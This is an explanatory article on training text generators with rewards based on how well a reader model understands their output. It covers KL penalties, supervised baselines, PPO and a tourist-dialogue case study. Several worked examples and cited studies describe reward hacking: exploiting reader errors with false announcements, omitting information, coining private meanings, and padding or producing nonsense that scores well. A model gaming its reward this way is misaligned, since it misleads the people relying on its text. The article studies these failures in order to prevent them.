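# Reward versus fidelity when a language generator is trained on how well a model understands it

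## Training a generator on whether a reader understands it

A language generator is a model that turns some input, such as a database record, a document or an image, into text. One way to train it is to pass its text to a second model and reward the generator whenever that model gets the right information from it. Researchers have tried this with dialogue systems, question writers, summarisers, translators and image describers. The method is appealing because people mostly write to be understood, and measuring how well a model understands a text costs far less than measuring how well a person does. But the second model can succeed on text that would mislead a person, or that no person could understand.

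The *generator* writes a text meant to convey a given message. The *reader* is a model that receives the text but not the message and uses the text to perform a task, such as reconstructing the message, answering a question, or accepting or rejecting a claim. An *understanding-based reward* is a number computed from how well the reader performs that task.

Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022), in *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*, built a typical version for a tourist information assistant. The message was a list of triples such as "inform, area, centre of town". The generator turned the list into a sentence, and a language understanding module predicted the triples from that sentence. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, used a looser test. One model summarised a passage, a second model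 answered a question about it using only the summary, and the reward measured how much that answer overlapped with the correct one.

Suppose a railway station uses a generator to write its announcements. Today's message is that the 9:40 to York leaves from platform 6 instead of platform 2, and may be ten minutes late. The reader turns each announcement into a record with three fields, for the train, platform and delay. The reward is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the reader's filled-in fields that are correct) and recall (the share of the true record's fields that the reader got right) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The generator gets a reward of 1 if the reader fills in all three fields correctly.

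### Learning from examples, then from reward

Training nearly always begins with supervised learning, in which engineers collect inputs paired with human-written texts and adjust the generator to make those texts more probable. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so training minimizes −Σ log p(token | input, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the human text. The resulting generator is the *supervised baseline*.

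This leaves two gaps. During supervised training the model always continues from words a person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. Hosking and Riedel (2019) point out in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* that it may cope badly with those mistakes. The second gap, which matters more here, is that examples record what people wrote, not what a given audience will understand. The station's archive probably has no announcements written for someone with little English standing under a broken loudspeaker. Ohashi and Higashinaka say they add a reward because it is impractical to write training data for every environment and every kind of user.

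Reinforcement learning needs no example answer to imitate. The generator samples several announcements according to its current probabilities, each is scored from the reader's output, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring announcements more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In a simple form, the adjustment for a sampled text *y* is proportional to (r(y) − b) times the gradient of log p(y), where r is the reward and b is a reference value, such as the average reward of all the samples for that message. If four announcements score 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, the average is 0.75, so the first two become more probable and the others less. The update uses only the score, so it does not distinguish a text that scored 1 by being clear from one that scored 1 through some accident of the reader, though engineers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving away from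 the supervised baseline.

The method can work as intended. In *Know your audience* (2022), a model captioned images for two fixed listener models, and its reward was the first listener's accuracy minus the second's. When the second listener received only the top-right corner of each image, the captioner began to mention objects outside that corner. The structure of the captions drifted little, as assessed by an independent language model.

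### What fidelity is

The station needs *fidelity*, which is agreement between the message and what the text ordinarily means to a human, rather than a high score for its own sake. A text can be fluent without being faithful, as when "The 9:40 to York leaves from platform 2" sends people to the wrong place, or faithful without being fluent, like "York 9:40 plat 6, mebbe 10 late". Reader success differs from both because it depends on what one particular model does with the words.

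Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, made similar distinctions for a game in which a speaker model has to lead a listener to one of two pictures. They call it structural drift when the speaker's language loses its grammar and fluency, semantic drift when the message stops fitting the picture, and pragmatic drift when a person would interpret the message differently from how the speaker assumes. They consider pragmatic drift perhaps the hardest to detect automatically, because measuring it requires knowing how a person would have interpreted the message.

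### Four ways for reward and fidelity to part

*Reward hacking* is gaining reward through a flaw in the reward rather than by doing the intended task. The station's generator could do this by exploiting a reader error. Suppose the reader always records the first platform number in a sentence. "The 9:40 to York has moved from platform 2 to platform 6 and may be ten minutes late" is true, but the reader records platform 2 and the score is 0.67. If the generator swaps the two numbers, the reader records platform 6 and the score is 1, but passengers go to platform 2, which is the wrong platform. Training therefore shifts probability from the true sentence to the false one. The generator may not settle on the false sentence, because "leaves from platform 6 today" is true and can also score 1. When both score 1, the reward doesn't favour either, so the result depends on what the baseline already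 favoured and what was sampled early in training. Something similar happened when Hosking and Riedel rewarded a question writer whenever a question answering model found the intended answer. One question it produced was "who in anglicans ?"

A generator can also raise its reward by leaving information out. Say the reader records the wrong number of minutes whenever an announcement mentions a delay. It then gets two fields out of three right, for an F1 of 0.67. If the generator drops the delay, the reader fills in only the other two fields, both correctly, so precision is 1, recall is 0.67, and F1 rises to 0.80. If the reward were precision alone, it would rise from 0.67 to 1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met this problem with long factual answers, which an automatic checker splits into claims and verifies against web searches. An answer with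 one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. When they fine-tuned a model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

When Chen and colleagues used precision alone as the reward in reinforcement learning, precision rose to 69.7% and, surprisingly, the number of supported facts rose too, to 30.0. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When they added a reward for detail, precision and the number of facts rose again, but the preference rate fell to 36.9% because the model was padding its answers with correct but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration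 attorney and then listing many true facts about immigration law.

The reward there never covered part of the task. The station's record has the same weakness. It has no field for certainty, so "will be ten minutes late" gets the same reward as "may be ten minutes late". The reader makes no mistake in such a case, but training gives the generator no reason to preserve the part of the message that the reward leaves out. Adding terms to the reward helps up to a point. Chen and colleagues raised the preference rate to 54.4%, at 68.1% precision, by combining precision with a reward for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's. Stöpler and colleagues had less success. Their basic reward did not favor brevity, and the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it. A length penalty then produced telegraphic text with fewer function words. A penalty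 for improbable wording reduced that effect considerably, but none of the variants improved the model's grammar.

The generator and the reader can also develop a private meaning for a word. If the station trains them together, "usual" might come to mean platform 6. "The 9:40 to York leaves from its usual platform" would then get full marks because the reader would understand platform 6, but passengers would go to platform 2, the usual one. Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar case, even though their speaker could only choose human-written captions that were true of the target picture. The speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener trained with the speaker chose correctly. The researchers could only speculate about what the phrase had come to mean to the two models, perhaps a yellow hat or something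 about the brightness of the pixels.

Freezing the reader makes this harder, because the reader can no longer adapt to the generator's habits. Stöpler and colleagues froze theirs partly for that reason, while noting that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical oddities in a fixed listener. (With a frozen reader, the difference between a private sense and a reader error is mostly a matter of description.)

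### Why training finds the bad cases

Even if the reader's score tracks what passengers understand on the announcements that station staff actually write, this may offer little protection. The correlation is an average over ordinary text, where the sentence with the swapped platforms hardly ever occurs, so that sentence barely affects the correlation, however inaccurate its score is. Reinforcement learning then changes which sentences are common, so the correlation may not hold for the text the generator learns to write.

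The amount of sampling also helps. Ohashi and Higashinaka trained for 60 rounds of 1,024 utterances, or 61,440 in all. A type of phrasing that the baseline produces once in 10,000 utterances would appear about six times in a run of that size, even if training didn't change its frequency. Each time the phrasing scores high, training makes it more likely to appear again.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this observation into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy, which is the system's behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary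 human driving, but optimising for speed breaks the correlation. This definition of reward hacking is narrower than everyday usage, since it excludes a generator that exploits its reader but still ends up slightly more faithful than the baseline.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a far stricter standard, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that only a rescaled copy of the true reward could pass, and a reward based on understanding is unlikely to be one. Goodhart's law is the older name for the general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One response, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to train against a set of plausible proxies at once.

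A single correlation can also hide where in its range a score agrees with human ratings. Hosking and Riedel found a correlation of 0.439 between the question answering model's score and human ratings of relevance. The score was good at identifying the worst questions but poor at separating the better ones. Good questions mostly scored high, but so did some that were not good. Training pushes the generator towards high scores, where the measure was least informative.

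Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. Their speaker had to identify one of three images of coloured shapes to a fixed listener, which determined its reward. With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹¹ possible strings of ten tokens. With the vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens used by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, there are about 10⁴⁷, and hardly any of them resemble the captions that the listener had learned from. Given an unfamiliar string, the listener put nearly all its probability on one image, whereas an ideal listener would have divided it evenly among the three. The speaker with the large vocabulary therefore had an enormous number of nonsense strings to try, and some were bound to make the listener confidently choose the right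 image. By the end of training, only about 1% of the tokens it produced came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours.

### Independent checks

That speaker succeeded 98% of the time with the listener that had trained it, and 94% of the time on new games with the same listener. With a second listener, which Wang and colleagues had trained separately, it succeeded only 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Testing on unseen data, the usual precaution in machine learning, would have missed this failure. With the small vocabulary, the drop was much smaller, from 99% to 80%.

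An *independent check* is a human rating, a second reader or another metric that played no part in the reward. The reader used for training can't provide this check, because the generator was trained to score well with it. A high score from that reader shows that the generator learned to do so, but the score would be just as high if the generator had only learned to exploit the reader's mistakes.

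It is harder to say how different the check has to be. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this question in machine translation, where developers often use one automatic metric to improve a system and a related metric to evaluate it. They had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose among them. For English to Chinese, choosing with the neural metric COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF, which counts overlapping characters with a reference translation, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. A drop in chrF is weak evidence by itself, since a good paraphrase can share few characters with the reference, but the researchers found the same kind of distortion between COMET and human scores. Choosing with BLEURT, a different neural metric, also inflated COMET, though less. Metrics built from similar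 data and architectures can share errors, which makes them weak checks on each other. These experiments used metrics to choose outputs and filter training data, not for reinforcement learning, and the researchers expect the distortion to be strongest where a metric picks the output directly.

In practice, researchers evaluate with different models or metrics from the ones they used for training or selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one model to select translations, five other metrics to score them, and human raters to judge the English–Japanese output. Chen and colleagues trained with a small judge model and their own fast version of the fact checker, then evaluated with GPT-4o and the original checker. They call the separate fact checker partial evidence against overfitting, and they had no human ratings, which by an earlier estimate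 would have cost about $4 per response. Both versions of the checker split an answer into claims and search the web for support, so either would pass the true but pointless facts about immigration law. The preference judge, which compared whole answers, exposed this padding.

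## How the KL penalty and the supervised baseline hold the generator back

The KL penalty restrains the generator while it learns, whereas an independent check can detect that the generator exploits its reader only after it has learned to do so. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's probability distribution has moved from the supervised baseline's.

Suppose a generator has to tell a caller that a restaurant is closed on Monday, and it has three possible outputs. The first is a vague sentence, "Opening days vary through the week". It has a probability of 0.90 under the baseline, and the reader recovers the message from it 15% of the time. The second is the explicit sentence, "The restaurant is closed on Monday", which has a probability of 0.099 and lets the reader recover the message 90% of the time. The third is a word jumble, "monday restaurant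 closed closed monday". Its probability is only 0.001, but the reader happens to recover the message from it every time. The reward is the reader's success rate, so the jumble gets the highest reward.

### Putting a price on distance

Write π(y) for the probability that the generator gives to a text y, and ρ(y) for the probability that the baseline gives to it. The divergence is a sum over all possible texts:

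KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the generator makes a text than the baseline does, averaged over the texts the generator writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. A generator that always wrote the explicit sentence would make it about 10 times more probable than the baseline does, a divergence of 2.3 nats. A generator that always wrote the jumble would make it 1,000 times more probable, a divergence of 6.9 nats.

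Training then maximises the expected reward minus a multiple of this distance:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x))

Here x is the message, y is the text the generator writes for it, r is the reward, and the penalty weight β is the amount of reader success subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a generator that always wrote the jumble would score 1.00 − 0.69 = 0.31, and one that always wrote the explicit sentence would score 0.90 − 0.23 = 0.67. At β = 0.02, the totals are 0.86 and 0.85, so the jumble scores slightly higher.

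Reinforcement learning scores one sampled text at a time, so the penalty has to become part of each text's score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this by replacing r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Their r came from a model of human preferences. Ohashi and Higashinaka took over the formula for their tourist assistant.

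The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio for the whole text is the sum of a log-ratio for each token:

log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σ log [π(token | x, earlier tokens) / ρ(token | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose that after "The restaurant is closed on" the baseline gives "Monday" a probability of 0.2 and the generator gives it 0.8. The log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.39, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for writing that word is about 0.14. A token that the generator makes less probable than the baseline does earns a small bonus, although the expected total penalty over the generator's own texts can't fall below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty is applied at each token and the reward only at the end of the text. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with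 Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the same arrangement because the model that supplies its reward is meant for complete, grammatical summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied and the generator near the kind of text on which the reward is valid. In their style experiments, people judged only the style, so the penalty also helped define the task by keeping the text coherent and on topic. This last reason applies fairly strongly to a reward based on understanding, because a reader's success rate does not directly measure grammar or ordinary usage, and the baseline is often the only part of the set-up that contains information about either.

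### Where the trade-off settles

The penalty on a text grows as the generator makes it more probable, so there comes a point at which pushing further no longer pays. To find that point for a given message, write the objective as a sum over texts and divide by −β, which turns maximising into minimising:

Σ π(y) {log [π(y) / ρ(y)] − r(y)/β}

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the expression in braces is the logarithm of π(y) divided by ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). These products don't add up to 1 over all texts, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

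π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z. Z depends only on the baseline, the rewards and β, so the generator cannot change it. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible generator is π\*. It gives each text the baseline's probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. Ziegler and colleagues used this result earlier, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves it line by line while deriving a method that optimises the same objective without reinforcement learning.

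For the restaurant, the formula gives the following.

| | Vague | Explicit | Jumble | Average reader success | KL from baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 81% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| β = 0.02 | about 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.96 | 4.4 |

At β = 1 the penalty is so strong that the generator barely moves, and four in five callers still hear the vague sentence. At β = 0.1 the penalty is useful because it lets the generator move away from the vague sentence while keeping the jumble rare. At β = 0.02 it is too weak, and most callers hear the jumble. But average reader success is highest at β = 0.02, so anyone who chose β by the reward alone would choose the worst of the three values.

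The explicit sentence is the most probable of the three for any β between about 0.022 and 0.34. The lower limit depends on the probability the baseline gives the jumble. If that probability had been one in 100,000, β could fall to about 0.011 before the jumble became the most probable. A baseline that hardly ever writes nonsense therefore allows a wider range of β.

At the optimum, every text has the same penalised reward. For β = 0.1, all three texts get 0.67: the jumble gets 1.00 − 0.33, the explicit sentence gets 0.90 − 0.23, and the vague one, which the generator now writes much less often than the baseline does, gets 0.15 + 0.52. Since no text scores above the average, the update no longer makes any text more likely.

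In the railway station example, the true sentence, "leaves from platform 6 today", and the false one with the platforms swapped earn the same reward. The formula implies that texts with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the baseline. If the baseline wrote the true sentence 10,000 times as often as the false one, so does the optimal generator. The penalty therefore protects the message only as well as the baseline did, since neither factor in the formula measures truth.

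### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, then normalises. Here the baseline is the prior over texts, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the trained generator approximates the posterior.

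The reading is clearest when the reward is the logarithm of the reader's success rate and β is 1. The factor exp(reward) is then the success rate, and the optimum is the distribution of the baseline's texts given that the reader understood them. For the restaurant, that is 60% vague, 40% explicit and 0.4% jumble. Roit and colleagues use a logarithmic reward of this kind. If β is 0.1 instead, the success rate is raised to the tenth power, as if the reader had been given the same text ten times and understood it every time. This stronger evidence moves the optimum to about 97% explicit and 3% jumble. At β = 0.02, which corresponds to fifty successes in a row, the jumble rises to 66%, because enough evidence can overturn even a very low prior if it isn't zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a vanishing one amounts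 to taking the evidence as absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Without it, the best generator puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, which they call distribution collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the baseline. Collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. If there were a single best way to say that the restaurant is closed, the generator would always use it. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for this in translation and summarisation, but they argue that a full distribution carries useful information about the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. The case is weaker still with an imperfect reader, because the restaurant's generator would collapse onto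 the jumble.

They also doubt whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for this kind of training. They argue that reward maximisation without the KL term degenerates, while a method that minimises a related divergence, but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. The label makes little difference in the restaurant example, since the optimum is the same under either description. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof of the equivalence for any β and treats it as a known result.

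The Bayesian view does separate choosing a target distribution from reaching it, and either step can fail on its own. At β = 0.02 the target is 60% jumble, so a better training algorithm would only bring the generator closer to that target. In practice, training often stops short of its target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one automatic reward by sampling many texts from the baseline and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After two million training samples, their generator's reward was still well below the best achievable at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing β.

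### What the supervised baseline is for

The supervised baseline is the reference for the penalty and usually also the starting point of training. The generator begins as an exact copy of it, so the penalty starts at zero and the early samples are already intelligible. The baseline also serves as a comparison in evaluation, to show what the reward training added. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used their supervised models in all these ways, and also to generate the first summaries that people compared. Ohashi and Higashinaka compared their generator with a GPT-2 model trained on the same dialogues with the same settings but without the reward, so a difference between the two comes from the reinforcement learning rather than from the data or the size of the model.

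The starting point matters as much as the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on human preferences, starting either from a general language model or from the same model after supervised training on human-written summaries. Starting from the general model produced mostly copied summaries, with 71% of sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles taken whole from the source. Starting from the supervised model cut this to 6% and 30%.

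The copier was much more accurate, however. The researchers checked each model's summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles. 26 of the copier's post summaries and 29 of its article summaries contained only supported statements. The summariser that started from supervised training managed 11 and 20, hardly better than the supervised model's 8 and 19 before any reward training. The summariser's paraphrases often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made them false. The samples are small, and copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the result shows that a generator can keep a baseline's mistakes along with its style.

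When training runs in rounds, an engineer can measure each round's KL from the model that the previous round produced instead of from a fixed reference. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tried this and notes that it weakens the restraint. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches the optimum given by the formula, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so ten rounds at β = 1 end where a single round at β = 0.1 would. In the restaurant example, β = 0.1 is the useful setting. After fifty rounds at β = 1, the generator reaches 60% jumble, although no single round moved it far.

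### Other ways to use the human examples

Instead of relying on a frozen copy of the baseline, or in addition to it, engineers can keep the supervised examples in the training itself. The simplest way is to mix the two objectives, and minimise

−J(π) + λ × (supervised loss)

where the supervised loss is the one that first trained the baseline and λ is a second weight to tune. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a variant that mixes in ordinary text from the model's original training. The KL penalty still needed careful tuning there. Weights of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

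A KL penalty averages over what the generator writes, so a phrasing the generator has dropped adds nothing to the penalty. A supervised loss mixed into training averages over what people wrote, so it becomes very large if the generator can no longer produce their phrasings. At β = 0.02, the KL divergence for the restaurant's generator is only 4.4 nats. But the generator almost never writes the vague sentence, and each example of it in the human data would now have a loss of about 36 nats. Mixing in the supervised loss would therefore bring the vague sentence back. The supervised loss helps keep the generator from forgetting how people write, but this is a drawback when training is supposed to improve on the human examples.

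Alternating between a few steps on the reward and a few on human examples has a similar effect. The ratio of the two kinds of step sets the balance between them, as λ does. Without a KL penalty, though, nothing stops the generator from drifting during the reward steps. The final generator also depends on whether training ends on reward steps or on human examples.

Filtering uses no reinforcement learning. Before training, engineers run the reader on the human-written examples and discard those on which it fails, then train the generator on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. Roit and colleagues built such a model for comparison. Their reader is an entailment model, which predicts whether a document supports a summary, and filtering with it kept 60% of a set of news summaries. Earlier work had found that only 20% of the summaries in that set followed from their articles, so the filter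 probably let many unsupported ones through. For another comparison model, they kept all the examples but put a phrase in front of each document to mark whether the reader had accepted its summary. When they used the trained model, they gave every document the phrase for an accepted summary. Both methods train the generator only on text that people wrote, so it can't learn a clearer phrasing than the examples contain.

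Reranking leaves the baseline's weights unchanged. The baseline writes several candidates, the reader scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Every output is therefore a text that the baseline itself produced, but the selection still favours the reader's errors. With 32 candidates, the restaurant's system would output the explicit sentence 93% of the time and the jumble about 3% of the time, much as training does at β = 0.1. With 1,000 candidates, it would output the jumble 63% of the time, so adding candidates has a similar effect to lowering β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies how closely reranking and KL-penalised training match as texts get longer. It states the penalty as a limit on the KL, within which training maximises reward.

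Rejection sampling is a closely related method in which the system discards a candidate if the reader fails on it and tries again. Korbak and colleagues count this as another way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. In the restaurant example, it gives exactly the same 60%, 40% and 0.4% as the logarithmic reward, with an average of 4.4 attempts per message. Both methods require extra computation at every use, whereas training requires it only once, in advance.

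### Fixed and adaptive penalty weights

Published values of β vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for Reddit summaries. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. These values are a poor guide to which penalty was stronger, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, and rewards can have very different ranges. An F1 score lies between 0 and 1, while the logarithm of a success rate has no lower limit. Roit and colleagues also use a different notation, weighting the reward by 1 − α and the penalty by α, which is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α).

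Within a single set-up, the best penalty weight is often a middle value, as in the restaurant example. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three weights and got the best final results at 0.03. Larger weights held the updates back, and smaller ones gave less stable gains. *AGPO* (2026) instead got its best results on mathematics problems with no penalty, with 77.2% correct on one test at β = 0 and 76.3% at β = 0.001. The paper attributes this to its method learning mostly from wrong answers and so depending less on the penalty. Having a program check the answers probably also helps, because it leaves less room for exploiting errors than a reader's interpretation does. But performance dropped noticeably when training at β = 0 continued for hundreds of updates.

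A fixed β doesn't fix how far the generator moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β adapt:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the generator has moved 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. It keeps rising until the generator comes back towards the target. If the generator has moved too little, β falls. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses a coarser version, which multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above target, divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below, and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15.

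Adapting β replaces the choice of β with the choice of a target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still discarded any run that ended at a distance of more than 20 from the original model, because the researchers had found that such runs tended to exploit the reward through repetition. *EXPO* (2026) adapts β to accuracy rather than distance, multiplying it by a bounded function of the share of the current batch that the model gets right. It argues that one value can't suit both hard and easy batches of problems.

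Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent evidence against a universal β in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They wanted to transfer what a small model had learned from reinforcement learning to another, often stronger, model without repeating the training. They compared the probabilities that the small model gave to the second model's text before and after that training, and used the log-ratio as the second model's reward. A KL penalty kept the second model close to its own starting point. With a suitable penalty, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 48.3% to 58.3%.

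When Feng and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalty weights, the best one depended on which models were paired. If the penalty was too weak, the second model could start producing text to which both versions of the small model assigned low probability, where the log-ratio was mostly noise. If it was too strong, the second model couldn't optimize the reward. No weight carries over from one pairing to another because, at the optimum, the log-ratio between a trained model and its baseline equals r/β minus a constant. The reward is therefore already divided by the β used to train the small model, and nobody can recover that β from the two versions alone.

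To remedy this, they raised the weight by 1% after each batch with a positive average reward and lowered it by 1% after each batch with a negative one, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. They measured success by accuracy in mathematics, not fidelity, and no reader interpreted the text. But as in the last row of the restaurant table, the reward couldn't be used to choose the right penalty weight, because a larger reward went with worse accuracy in one pairing and with the best accuracy in another.

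## A dialogue system rewarded when a language understanding module recovers its intent

Ohashi and Higashinaka call their tourist information assistant ANTOR. It is one of the easier systems of this kind to inspect, because each message is a short, explicit list and anyone can judge what the resulting sentence would tell a tourist. It also has a fixed penalty weight of 0.1 and a language understanding module that stays the same throughout training.

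### The messages and the models

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user with a task such as booking a hotel. One part of the system decides what to communicate next and passes this to the generator as a *dialogue act*, a set of triples that each contain an intent, a slot and a value. The intent combines a topic with an action, such as recommending a restaurant or requesting details for a taxi. The slot names a kind of information and the value supplies it. To tell a tourist that there are 21 restaurants in the centre, the system uses two triples, (Inform-Restaurant, Choice, 21) and (Inform-Restaurant, Area, centre of town). When the system asks for information, the value is a question mark.

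The examples came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations between a tourist and a clerk. Annotators had labelled the clerk's sentences with dialogue acts, which gave 56,750 pairs of act and sentence. The supervised baseline was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, trained for five passes through these pairs.

Ohashi and Higashinaka used two language understanding modules, in separate experiments. MILU is a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, and BERT is a Google language model already trained on a large body of general text. Both assign intents to the sentence as a whole and then mark which words fill which slots. They learned from the same 56,750 pairs as the generator, so any quirk in the annotation affected all three.

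### Computing the reward

If A is the intended act and A′ is the act that the reader predicts, the reward is

r(A, A′) = F1(A, A′) × average idf of the correctly predicted triples

Inverse document frequency (idf) gives rarer pairs of intent and slot more weight. It is usually the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the pair. Without this weighting, greetings and other routine acts would dominate training.

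In one test case, the assistant has to ask a taxi passenger for a departure point and a time, so the act contains (Request-Taxi, Depart, ?) and (Request-Taxi, Leave, ?). The paper doesn't list the weights, but the first pair occurs 142 times in a test set of 7,372 utterances, which suggests a weight of about log(7,372/142) = 3.95. Suppose the second pair has the same weight. If BERT predicts both triples correctly, F1 is 1 and the reward is 3.95. If it gets one right and labels the other as a train request, precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and the reward is 1.97. If it labels both as train requests, nothing matches, so the reward is zero.

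The KL penalty is then subtracted from the reward. If the trained generator makes a sentence 1,000 times as probable as the baseline does, the penalty is 0.69, which reduces a reward of 3.95 to 3.26.

The rarity weights make this penalty much weaker. With a weight of 3.95, β = 0.1 restrains the generator only as much as β = 0.025 would if the reward were plain F1. At the theoretical optimum, a gain of 3.95 in reward would multiply a sentence's relative probability by exp(39.5), or about 10¹⁷, which is enough to make almost any sentence the baseline could produce likely. Training stopped far short of that optimum. The low learning rate and the limit of 60 rounds may well have done more than the penalty to keep ANTOR's output close to ordinary English.

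The formula can also reward leaving out a triple, because it averages the weights only over the triples that the reader gets right. Suppose an act has one rare triple of weight 5 and one common triple of weight 1. If the sentence conveys both, F1 is 1, the average weight is 3, and the reward is 3. If the generator leaves out the common triple, F1 falls to 0.67 but the average weight rises to 5, for a reward of 3.3. Omission raises the reward whenever the rare triple weighs more than three times as much as the common one. By the same estimate as before, recommending a restaurant's price has a weight of about 5.0, so for omission to raise the reward, the other triple would have to occur in nearly a fifth of all utterances. A stock question about whether the tourist needs anything else might be that common, but few other triples would be. Ohashi and Higashinaka report no omissions of this kind,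 and they can't have been widespread, since the unweighted F1 rose.

### Training with PPO

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. A small extra layer on the generator learns to predict the reward. The actual reward minus the predicted reward is the *advantage*, which takes the place of r − b in the simple update described earlier.

PPO reuses each round's 1,024 sentences several times, four in this case, which could push the generator too far on the evidence of a few lucky sentences. To prevent this, it maximises

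min(q × advantage, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where q is a token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and clip forces q into the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, making a good token more than 20% likelier brings no further gain in that round. The next round starts from the new probabilities, however. Sixty increases of 20% would multiply the odds of a token about 56,000 times, so clipping gives little protection against gradual drift. Only the KL penalty compares the generator with the original baseline.

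### Better recovery, different wording

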